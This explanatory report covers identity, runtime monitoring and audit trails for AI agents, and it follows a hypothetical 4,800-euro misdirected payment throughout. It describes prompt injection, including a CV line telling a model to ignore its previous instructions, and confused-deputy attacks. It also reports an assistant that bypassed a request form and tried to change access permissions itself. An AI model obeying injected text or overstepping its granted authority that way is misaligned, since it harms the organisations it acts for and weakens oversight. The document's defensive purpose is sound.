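# Runtime monitoring, identity binding and audit trails for AI agents

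## How AI agents act, and what it means to monitor, identify and audit them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan and take actions through tools over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also send an e-mail, edit a file or make a payment. Organisations that let agents act for them need to see what the agents are doing, stop harmful actions in time and find out afterwards what happened. Runtime monitoring means observing a running agent's actions to detect trouble. Identity binding verifiably links an action to the agent instance (the particular running copy) that took it, and to the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acted for. An audit trail is the set of records from which other people can later establish what an agent did, under what authority and on what information.

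Definitions of "agent" vary somewhat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes a system with at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world towards long-range goals, and the less a human intervenes or specifies how to reach them. Under both definitions, the system largely chooses its own steps, which makes agents difficult to supervise.

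### One run, step by step

In a hypothetical firm, a purchasing agent reads supplier e-mails and contracts and is allowed to pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros by passing the details to a payment sub-agent. One day it pays 4,800 euros to the wrong account. Current software could do everything described here.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and describes the same loop as the core of every agent. The software first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and some facts about the environment, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as reading a file. The software, not the model, carries out the call, then appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats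 until the model returns a message for the user. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

In the purchasing case, the instruction might be to settle the week's invoices. The model requests the unread supplier e-mails, and the software fetches them and adds them to the prompt. The model then requests the matching contract. Next, it passes a payee, an account number and an amount to the payment sub-agent, which runs its own loop and ends with a call to the bank. This ordered sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results is the agent's trajectory. Nobody at the firm wrote it, and a different e-mail might have changed it.

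Some details of the loop matter for supervision. Text that enters the prompt at an early step can shape a payment many steps later, whoever wrote the text. A check can run between the model's request and its execution. Bolin notes that servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, can change their list of tools in the middle of a conversation. Codex's sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, so tools from those servers have to enforce their own limits. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text that the model can take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, part of it encrypted. The prompt at the end of a long run is therefore not a full record of the run, and anyone who wants one must keep it separately.

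### What ordinary controls take for granted

Ordinary access control starts from an access control list, which an older NIST glossary defines as a register of the users, machines and processes that have permission to use a resource, and the types of access they have. It also involves account management, in which people request accounts and administrators issue them, track what each account may do, and close them. These permissions and the firm's 5,000-euro limit are static policies, meaning rules that someone fixes before the run and that do not depend on what the agent has done so far.

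Logging relies on the same accounts. Under NIST's standard requirement, which Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces, an audit record must include the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any person or thing involved. The purpose, according to an earlier requirement quoted in CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, is to let organisations trace each user's actions uniquely to that user and hold them accountable.

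Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that agents differ from employees and conventional services, the two kinds of account holder for which organisations built this machinery. Employees stay for years and services run for months, but an agent instance may exist for a single task. An engineer can list everything a service might attempt by reading its code, but an agent's model chooses its actions and their parameters during the run. Anyone who can call a model over the internet can also create an agent, so a firm has to search for its agents and cannot rely on a list of those it set up. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a vendor, Aurite AI, and offer a design argument without measured outcomes. The purchasing case nonetheless supports their point about parameters, because the dispute is about one payment, and a network rule that lets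 the agent reach the bank's payment interface does not restrict which payments it may make.

Agents may also start other agents. Chan and colleagues observe that an agent could call copies of itself, or even train a new one, and that each sub-agent is another possible point of failure. Stopping the original agent may not be enough, because its sub-agents can keep running, and in 2024 the field lacked methods for determining when an agent had created one. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related security problem, the "confused-deputy" attack, in which one agent gains a privilege it should not have by working through another agent that has it. For example, a purchasing agent without access to the bank could do harm through a payment sub-agent that accepts every request it makes.

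Sources differ on how much of this is new. *AgentDID* (2026) holds that agents challenge the core assumptions of existing identity systems, which are designed for long sessions and central control of permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) likewise concludes that authentication has to move from verifying a lasting, embodied person to vouching for short-lived, replaceable software. NIST's *Back to the Future* instead attributes many of the present problems to decades-old bad habits, in which people share their own passwords with agents or give them long-lived keys that anyone who finds them can use. It treats existing standards as the foundation to build on.

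Both positions can be right about different things. Engineers already know how to handle agents' short lives, and Oswal and Cadeddu concede that identity systems for cloud software fit agents far better than those for people. The model's choice of action is harder to handle, and better credentials cannot determine which permissions an agent will need. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST consultation paper, ask how anyone can establish "least privilege", the rule that a party should hold only the permissions it needs, when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

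### Four questions about one payment

The 4,800-euro payment raises four questions that people tend to confuse in everyday speech. Authentication checks whether a party is who or what it claims to be. Here, the payment sub-agent presents a credential and the bank's system finds it genuine. Authorisation determines whether that party may take this particular action. The sub-agent may make the payment because the amount is under the limit and the firm never restricted the accounts. Both checks work as intended, but the money still goes to the wrong place.

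Attribution means establishing which agent instance acted and for whom. If the firm runs forty copies of the purchasing agent on one shared key, the bank's log shows only that key, not which copy acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that an agent's identity today is often just such a generic "client ID". If an employee in accounts lends the agent her own login, the log shows her name, and as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, the agent's actions can't be distinguished from hers in any later log.

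Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain an action and bear its consequences. Even if investigators prove that the seventeenth copy sent the payment on behalf of the purchasing department, the firm must still decide whether the loss falls on the department, the agent's supplier, the bank or itself. Security vocabulary blurs this distinction between accountability and attribution. In one sense listed in the NIST glossary, accountability means that an individual is answerable to proper authority for loss or misuse. In another, it means that actions "may be traced uniquely" to an entity. For human users the two senses mostly coincide, because the person named in the log can also answer for the action. A payment of 4,800 euros can be traced to an agent instance that ended an hour ago, but that instance cannot repay the money.

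This is why Booth and colleagues ask, under a separate heading, auditing, how to bind an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can later plausibly deny them. In the purchasing case, that means following the delegation chain, the sequence of grants of authority from the firm through the purchasing agent to the payment sub-agent and the final transfer.

### Drift, misuse and compromise

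The wrong payment could have come about through drift, misuse or compromise. Drift occurs when an agent departs from its assigned task or earlier behaviour without anyone intending it. For example, forty invoices into a long run, the purchasing agent might begin to treat emptying the queue as its goal and fill in a missing account number from an expired contract. Misuse occurs when an authorised person uses an agent for a forbidden end, as when an employee who is allowed to instruct the agent gives it a friend's account number. Compromise occurs when an outsider redirects the agent.

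NIST draws similar lines in its request for information. It separates attacks on a model, including deliberately planted backdoors, from the risk that an uncompromised model may still do damage, for example by meeting the letter of its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. This second category is wider than drift, since a model may pursue a bad objective from its first step, but neither requires an attacker. The request does not cover the misuse of agents for cyberattacks.

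Agents are usually compromised through prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source works as an instruction to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never interacts with the system directly. The purchasing agent is exposed to the same attack because it reads what suppliers send. A forged e-mail could contain a line, invisible to a human reader, saying that the supplier has changed banks.

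David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the weakness is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, an attacker puts commands into a field meant for data. Databases handle commands and data differently, so programmers can block the attack by marking the field so that its contents are never interpreted as a command. A language model does not separate the two; it predicts the next token (roughly, a fragment of a word) from all the text before it. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to favour some instructions over others, or by marking which text is data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever remove the risk entirely, and he calls the models "inherently confusable" deputies.

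The cause matters because each one has a different remedy. A drifting agent needs correction, a dishonest employee needs discipline, and a forged e-mail calls for checking every other agent that read it. Yet the bank's record may be identical in all three cases, showing a completed transfer of 4,800 euros, at a certain time, from a valid credential, with all six elements of the standard audit record present. The evidence that distinguishes the cases is further back in the trajectory, in the e-mail, the employee's instruction or the expired contract.

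### The proposal of 2024

The idea of treating identity, monitoring and records as a set goes back to a paper that Chan and colleagues presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing in June 2024. Agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks at the time, but Chan and colleagues expected them to improve. They argued that governments and the public would need "visibility", by which they meant information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assessed three kinds of measure.

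An agent identifier shows whether an AI agent took part in an interaction, and possibly which one. It can be as simple as a header on a request to an outside service. Its designers must decide which outputs carry it, who may see it, and whether it identifies a particular instance or only shows that an agent was involved. They can attach an "agent card" with details such as the underlying system, the instance's permissions and the people behind it. If third parties reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on its transactions to the card and ask the deployer, the organisation that operates the agent, to investigate or shut it down.

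Real-time monitoring, in the paper's sense, covers both flagging bad behaviour and filtering it out. It is useful to separate runtime monitoring, which only detects bad behaviour, from runtime enforcement, which decides whether to allow, refuse or pause a proposed action before it takes effect. Chan and colleagues compare the pause to a bank suspending an account on suspicion of fraud. They also stress that monitoring does not require anyone to store logs, just as a messaging filter can delete a harmful message without keeping the conversation. Because a monitor acts immediately, it finds only what it can recognise immediately, such as a breach of a clear rule, a leak of sensitive data or a striking anomaly. Some problems, such as price-fixing, also show up only across a group of agents.

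Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later trace the source of a harm. Different parties hold different parts of this record. The deployer can in principle see everything that enters or leaves the agent, while a bank that the agent contacts, for example, sees only the requests that reach it. Because some harms appear late, the logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone.

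Chan and colleagues offered a range of options, from light to intrusive, and asked for more research on feasibility rather than immediate adoption. They warned that if agents come to act for people across much of life, information about the agents will be close to information about their users, which governments or deployers could abuse. They also recognised that someone running a freely downloadable agent on private hardware can bypass the deployers on whom most of the scheme relies.

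### Where the weight should rest

The 2024 paper presents its measures as complementary, and few people would argue for using only one. People disagree about which to rely on most, and the options now include a much older approach, restricting what software can access.

One view is that verifiable identity should come first, because no rule or record is reliable until it is tied to a known agent with a known principal. On this view, the firm's initial mistake was to let forty copies share a key. NIST leans this way when it calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to whoever operates them. Another view is that checks during execution matter most. Oswal and Cadeddu describe the governance of agents as a runtime problem, and a check at the moment of payment could have caught an account number that the supplier had never used before. David C puts more trust in limits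 built into the design, which hold even when the model has been fooled. For example, a payment sub-agent that can pay only accounts on an approved list cannot send money elsewhere. A fourth view is that detailed records matter most, because some bad payments will pass every check and the firm must then be able to show an auditor, an insurer or a court how this one happened.

The choice between these views depends partly on facts. If agents often drift in ways no one could have listed beforehand, fixed limits will miss much of that drift, but checks during the run help only if monitors notice it. The case for detailed records depends on whether investigators can use them to reconstruct an incident and tell a forged e-mail from a dishonest employee. The dispute is also about who should answer for an agent when several organisations contributed to its action, and how much loss of privacy and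 use of storage is reasonable to find out.

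## The case for giving every agent its own verifiable identity

If forty copies of a firm's purchasing agent share one key, and the bank's log shows only that key, the firm cannot tell which copy made a payment. It then cannot look up the e-mails that copy read, or suspend that copy without suspending the other thirty-nine. People who put identity first argue that every check, limit or record has to refer to some agent, and that none can be more precise than the identifier it uses.

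The fullest version of the case comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds working examples of security standards from commercial products. Booth and colleagues opened its project on agents with a consultation paper in February 2026. NIST followed in August with the post *Back to the Future*, which asks organisations to treat agents like "first-class entities".

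Much of the industry supports giving each agent its own identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) tells organisations to extend their existing identity systems to model agents as distinct identities with their own lifecycle. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of replies to NIST's inquiry into agent security, lists Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those asking for unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. Some of these companies sell identity products, so their support is better evidence of what the industry is ready to build than of what works.

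### Shared keys and borrowed accounts

NIST objects to the habit of lending agents passwords. This undermines non-repudiation, the security term for making actions impossible to deny plausibly, on which payments and health records depend. If a clerk in accounts had lent the purchasing agent her login, she could truthfully deny making the 4,800-euro payment. But a dishonest clerk who had made the payment herself could also deny it, and the firm could not tell from the log whether the denial was true.

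Developers also give agents API keys, fixed strings that a program sends to a service to gain access. An API key usually gives access to the whole service. A bearer token is somewhat better because it can include limits on its use, but anyone who holds it can use it. Agents carry these credentials across many tools and networks, and NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Someone who finds a key in a log meant to record who acted can therefore use it to act under the agent's name.

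A third habit is to run the agent on an employee's computer under her account. Developers like this, but the agent can then do anything her account allows, and the organisation has no central register of its agents.

Most figures on how common these habits are come from surveys in which vendors had a stake. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, funded the work and helped write the questionnaire. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the results. Asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action, 43% of respondents named a shared or generic service account, 31% a human user's identity, 52% an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a piece of software) and 36% a dedicated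 identity for the agent. With the 12% who were unsure, the answers add up to 174%, so many organisations evidently use several arrangements at once.

The survey's better-known figure comes from its press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which says that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity. The finding in the report itself is weaker. There, 32% could distinguish them "very clearly", and the 68% includes everyone else, even respondents who could tell them apart fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly. Both results may be accurate, since an engineer might be able to trace a payment after a day's work even if the log doesn't identify the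 agent at a glance. But the tracing figures are based on respondents' opinions of their own ability, which the survey didn't test.

Other survey answers depend less on wording. Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's access is typically based on its own permissions, while 23% said that it follows the permissions of the human making the request. A third did not know how often their agents' credentials change. The work involved may explain the shortcuts, since Baron also reports that 43% estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for one typical agent takes between one and ten days. However, 18% of the sample said that they used no agents. If they also answered the later questions, some of the results reflect expectations rather than practice.

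Two further surveys support the same conclusion. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 84% of organisations in a survey commissioned by Strata Identity, another vendor, doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. In a separate survey, the Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about, and an organisation cannot issue an identity to an agent it has not found. Together, the surveys make it likely that shared and borrowed identities are common, but they depend too heavily on sponsors and self-assessment to establish an exact share.

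### How a program proves what it is

A new agent instance needs a credential, but if someone has to give it a password first, the firm has only moved the problem. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, avoids the initial password. SPIRE is a program that implements it. Booth and colleagues put both on their list of standards for the project. The process has five steps:

1. An administrator registers a description of the software. For example, any process that runs from a certain program image, under a certain system account, counts as a purchasing agent.
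2. SPIRE places a helper program on each machine. The helper proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with a statement that the cloud provider has signed.
3. When the purchasing agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity and presents no secret. The helper asks the operating system which process is making the request and looks up its properties. This check is called attestation.
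4. If the properties match the registered description, the server signs a credential that contains the agent's name and a public key. The matching private key stays with the agent.
5. The credential expires soon, often within an hour, and the helper renews it for as long as the process keeps running.

No one has to paste a secret into a file, and a stolen credential soon stops working. However, the service at the other end must accept such credentials, and many services still take only fixed keys. Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), an interview with KloudStax's chief technology officer, Vinay Thakker, describes a workaround. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service, keeps the key and attaches it to each request, so the agent never sees it.

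Thakker has also seen proxies fail. A proxy that attaches the key to any request will also attach it to requests from a hijacked agent. If all the agents share one credential behind the proxy, they look identical in the service's logs, which brings back the original problem. He recommends giving each agent its own identity for authenticating to the proxy and a list of permitted destinations.

### Acting for someone without taking her name

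The SPIFFE credential establishes which software is running but not whom it is working for. NIST turns to OAuth for that second task. OAuth is the standard most applications use to access part of a user's account on another service without the user's password. An authorisation server issues an access token, a signed and time-limited statement of what the holder may do, and the service that receives the token checks its signature and limits. The Model Context Protocol already uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents.

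An OAuth token can hide the agent using it. The 2020 Token Exchange standard, an OAuth extension, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that names only the clerk, and no service can tell the two apart within the scope of that token. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for the clerk.

To obtain a delegated token, the purchasing agent sends the authorisation server one token for the clerk and another for itself. The server checks both, consults the firm's policy, and issues a new token with the clerk in a field called "subject" and the agent in a field called "actor". A service that stores both fields can later show that the clerk's agent, not the clerk herself, made the request.

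Thakker therefore recommends that an agent doing a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, should run under its own identity alone. An agent doing a task for one person should also carry that person's identity, and should be able to do only what both of them are allowed to do. If the clerk may approve payments of up to 20,000 euros and the agent's own limit is 5,000, the agent can approve only up to 5,000. It also cannot pay a supplier outside the clerk's remit, even if another clerk could.

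The rule is harder to apply when one run serves several people. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for multiple principals within a single task. If the purchasing agent settles invoices for three departments in one batch, a token with one subject will be wrong for two of them, so the agent needs a separate token for each department. NHIMG's *AIMS and agent identity*, a commentary on the draft agent identity model AIMS, notes that the system also has to preserve who authorised a delegation, what it covers and when it should stop being valid. This is harder than ordinary credential management because the proper limits may change with the task.

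### Making a stolen token useless

Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension from 2023, ties a token to a key. The purchasing agent generates a private and a public key, and sends the public key when it requests a token. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of that key into the token. With every request it then makes, the agent sends a new statement signed with the private key. The statement contains the request's address and type, the time and a number that the agent never reuses. The receiving service checks the signature against the fingerprint.

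Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot produce the signature, so NIST recommends DPoP against many kinds of token theft. DPoP does not protect against an attacker who can make the agent itself send the request, because the signature is then genuine. In Help Net Security's interview, Thakker warns that a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, is still a long-lived secret if it is stored in the same environment as the agent.

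### Two tokens for one payment

When the purchasing agent passes a payment to its sub-agent, it should pass on less authority than it holds. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, make this possible by replacing a broad permission such as "payments" with a detailed description of an action. A careful firm might issue the following two tokens, simplified here, to the copies involved.

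| Part of the token | Purchasing agent, copy 17 | Payment sub-agent, copy 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whose authority) | Clerk 204 in accounts | Clerk 204 in accounts |
| Actor (which agent) | Purchasing agent, copy 17 | Payment sub-agent, copy 3, called by purchasing agent, copy 17 |
| Audience (where it is valid) | The firm's payment service | The bank's payment interface |
| Permitted action | Request payment of this week's invoices, up to 5,000 euros each | Make one payment of 4,800 euros to the account ending 0417, for invoice 1182 |
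| Bound key | Fingerprint of copy 17's public key | Fingerprint of copy 3's public key |
| Expiry | 10:00 | 09:04 |

If the bank enforces every line, it can refuse a second payment, a larger amount, a different account or a request from anyone without copy 3's private key. An investigator who starts from the bank's record can follow the actor field back to copy 17 and the clerk.

Several services inside the firm may handle the request between the two agents, such as one that checks the ledger and one that converts currencies. Transaction Tokens, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, are meant for requests that pass between services like these. A token service in the firm issues a short-lived signed token that contains the clerk's identity and the payment details for a single transaction. Each service passes the token on with its own request. No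 service can change the amount without breaking the signature, and a compromised service cannot invent a transaction for a clerk who never started one. NIST values the draft because it could help ensure that authority narrows as people and agents delegate it.

These formats can express a narrower grant, but they do not set how narrow it should be. Under the Token Exchange standard, that depends on the authorisation server's policy, and a badly configured server could give the sub-agent more power than the purchasing agent had. The standard also has a receiving service base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors in the chain as information only. So if the firm suspends copy 17, its own server must refuse to issue further tokens on copy 17's behalf, because the firm cannot rely on the bank to reject requests that list copy 17 as an earlier actor.

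The bank must take part as well. Transaction Tokens are for use within one organisation's systems, so the firm has to exchange them for a credential the bank accepts. NIST mentions an emerging standard that builds on OAuth, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. A bank that supports none of this may record only that the firm's software made a payment, leaving the more detailed chain in the firm's records alone.

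### Down to the running copy

All of this helps with attribution only if the names in the tokens refer to individual agent instances, which SPIFFE does not guarantee. Forty copies that run from the same program image under the same system account all fit the same registered description, so they receive the same name unless the firm arranges otherwise. This is sensible for ordinary cloud software, whose copies are interchangeable. But copies of an agent stop being interchangeable as soon as they read different e-mails, because the text one copy reads may redirect it without affecting the others.

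Even a separate name for each process may be too coarse, since one process can handle several runs in succession. The software that starts a run has to assign it an identifier and make sure the tokens include it. The firm can then suspend a single run or cancel its credentials, and can match a payment to the right trajectory. Booth and colleagues left open whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. A workable compromise would be a fixed identity for the purchasing agent as a product, with its owner and purpose attached, and a temporary one for each run.

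### What a valid credential leaves open

Attestation checks the properties of a process when that process requests a credential. For the purchasing agent, the process is only the software around the model. The model itself often runs on a provider's servers. If the firm or the provider switched to another version of the model, copy 17 would keep the same name, keys and valid token. To know which version chose the payee, the firm has to get that information from the provider and record it separately.

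The credential reveals even less about purpose. If a forged e-mail has persuaded copy 17 that the supplier changed banks, or if copy 17 has drifted into emptying the queue regardless of the consequences, it still holds its private key and passes every test of possession. The account ending 0417 in the table above may be the wrong one, but the bank will still find the token valid, because the authorisation server signed the number that the purchasing agent supplied. DPoP does not help, since its signed statement covers the address and type of a request but not the body, where a payee's account would normally appear.

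Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, raised this difficulty at an industry conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said an agent may show that someone authenticated it with a valid passkey, even though nobody has verified its specific intent. Booth and colleagues asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but a language model's statement of intent is just more text, and a redirected agent could produce a reassuring one. They also proposed tracking the sources of prompts and input data so that access decisions could take them into account. That would address the forged e-mail more directly, because the firm could treat an account number differently when it came from outside.

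### Identity is not authority

Critics go further and argue that the emphasis on identity is misplaced. In a comment under NIST's August post, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies cited his own response, titled "Identity Is Not Authority". He argues that after a system has identified an agent and let it in, the system must still establish authority for each consequential action, and should not carry out the action if it cannot. Another reader observed that an agent can switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a new path to the same goal. The run as a whole can then depart from the intent behind the original grant, even if every identity is known and every authorisation is valid.

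Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes how this happened without an attacker. Developers were testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly. A verified login for the tester and a separate identity for the assistant would have correctly identified them both, but would not have determined whether the assistant could grant access.

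The article's remedy is to make each authorisation cover a single act. If an employee wants to view a dashboard, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only action the agent may take, which is to submit one request for viewing access. The permission expires if unused, and the request system accepts it only once. To request access to a different dashboard, the agent needs a new confirmation from her, in a form it cannot produce itself. Token Exchange covers the identities, and Rich Authorization Requests covers the description of the act.

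Pindrop, which works on fraud detection in call centres and virtual meetings, told NIST that static credentials are an insufficient basis for trust in high-risk settings. It wants access decisions to also take continuous account of context and behaviour. Its design still includes identity, through a "delegation provenance chain" that connects an agent's actions to the human authorisation behind them.

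The objection shows that better credentials alone would not have stopped the 4,800-euro payment, but it is a poor reason to do without them. To enforce a rule that copy 17 may pay only approved suppliers, a system must be able to recognise copy 17. To enforce a rule about what the clerk may delegate, it must be able to verify that she is the one delegating. The critics' own designs first identify the agent and the user, then decide whether to allow the action.

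NIST has moved towards this position. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out principles for such systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten principles give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and revocable access. They also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. Under these principles, identity is one necessary part of a control. Preventing a confused-deputy attack, for example, takes several of them together: delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same facts.

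### How ready the standards are

A separate dispute is whether existing standards are adequate for agent identity. The NCCoE received over 600 formal responses to its February paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told the conference in autumn that respondents disagreed about whether to evolve existing standards or start afresh, and that more of them favoured evolution, Biometric Update reported. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when the NCCoE begins this kind of work.

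OAuth and SPIFFE are widely used, and in September NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Transaction Tokens and other ways of carrying a delegation across many systems are newer. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, wrote in its reply to NIST's separate security inquiry that agents and their users expect fine-grained answers from an identity layer whose use and deployment are still maturing. A firm may therefore have a standard for every row of the table above but payment software that supports only half of them.

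NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and its project is meant to close the gap. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page under its new title ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI), still invites comments and offers a summary of those already received. The centre plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with example designs. Until those exist, the case for identity rests on reasoning from known failures and on experience with other kinds of software. It lacks a measured comparison showing that agents with their own credentials are easier to trace or contain.

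### Agents that come from outside

The argument is strongest inside a single firm, which can register its agents, run the authorisation server and refuse service to anything without a credential. A supplier whose web shop the purchasing agent visits can do none of this. It did not issue the agent's credential and cannot inspect the machine the agent runs on. Booth and colleagues did not include external agents from untrusted sources in the project's first phase, because organisations have more control over their own agents and more visibility into them.

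Websites have traditionally identified a visiting program by a line of text it sends, which any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a proposal supported by Cloudflare and submitted to the IETF, uses a cryptographic signature instead. The company that operates an agent publishes a public key under its own internet domain, the agent signs its requests, and the website fetches the key to check the signatures. The website can then distinguish a well-known operator's agent from an impostor. The signature does not show which copy of the agent is visiting, which customer sent it, or whether that customer agreed to a purchase. According to the Technology Policy Institute, GoDaddy has suggested to NIST a naming service for agents that also builds on domain names.

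Consumers' own agents are even harder to identify. When a shopper gives an agent her password for an online shop, the agent looks like her to the shop, which has little influence over what identity, if any, the agent has. NIST concedes that businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from a human. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is studying credentials for agents that could be bound to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy to use. It has since decided to cover consumer agents as well as those inside companies, and plans demonstrations for both.

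An organisation that accepts an identity issued by another is also exposed to the issuer's weaknesses. In a comment on NIST's post, the company Hushmesh argued that an agent inherits the trust boundary of the organisation that runs it, including its administrators, key management and policy systems. A bank that accepts the firm's tokens relies on all of these, and each further organisation in a chain adds more dependencies. Hushmesh concludes that agents need a new foundation in which outsiders can verify those dependencies themselves. It has been working on such a system, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the dependence is real. A thief who controlled the firm's authorisation server could issue valid tokens for a clerk who was on holiday.

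*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, groups deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several may operate under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The report lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that its proposed controls depend on. The firm and its bank fall into the middle group, and can agree by contract which tokens the bank will accept and what it will log. A supplier that receives an order from an unknown agent has no such contract. It can verify a signature and a domain name, and must decide how much to sell on that evidence.

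## The case for checking actions while the agent runs

A firm that knows which agent it is dealing with must still decide whether to allow the agent's next action. Supporters of runtime enforcement argue that this decision depends on what the agent has already done, because actions that would each be acceptable alone may be harmful together. They therefore want to govern the whole sequence of actions.

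*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that reads a database and then sends an e-mail outside the company. Both actions are part of the agent's job, but together they may leak confidential data, and an inspector who saw only one of them could not tell. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that develops software for this kind of control. The paper contains no experiments, so its claims rest on its argument and formal model.

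### A policy as a function

At the centre of the model is a policy function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number between 0 and 1

The number is the probability that the agent's next action would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, with details on file such as its owner and purpose.
- P is the partial path, meaning every step so far with its inputs and outputs.
- s* is the action the agent proposes. It includes the parameters but not the result, since the action has not happened yet.
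- Σ is the organisation's shared state, which holds facts that no single run contains.

A bank that separates its advisers from its traders would need state shared across agent runs. If an advisory agent that has read about a pending deal asks a trading agent for help, both agents may stay within their permissions while the bank breaks its rule on separation. Only a checker with access to both runs can detect that breach.

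A list of permitted actions is a special case of this function that uses only A and the type of s*. It gives 0 if the type is on the list and 1 otherwise. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never send customer data", makes bad paths less likely but cannot stop one, and it does not count as a policy in this model.

Most organisations have several policies, so Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores into one: v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ). A checker that blocked every task would prevent all violations, but the agents would do no work. They therefore aim for the most useful work possible within a fixed budget of expected violations.

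### A rule with two states

The purchasing agent has to read contracts, some of them confidential, and write to suppliers. Suppose the firm wants to forbid outside e-mail after the agent has read a confidential contract. A list of permitted actions cannot express this rule, because the rule depends on the order of events. If the list includes both actions, the agent can read a confidential contract and then e-mail it out, but if the list omits either one, the agent cannot do its job.

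A machine with two states can express it. Each run starts in the "open" state.

| Current state | Agent asks to read a confidential contract | Agent asks to send an outside e-mail | Agent asks for anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Allow, and move to "restricted" | Allow | Allow |
| Restricted | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The checker has to store only one fact about the run. Kaptein and colleagues expect most practical policies to work similarly. The checker keeps a few values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data so far and whether a person has given approval, and updates them after each step, so it doesn't have to reread thousands of steps. The check relies on someone having labelled the contracts, since a confidential contract without a label would leave the run unrestricted.

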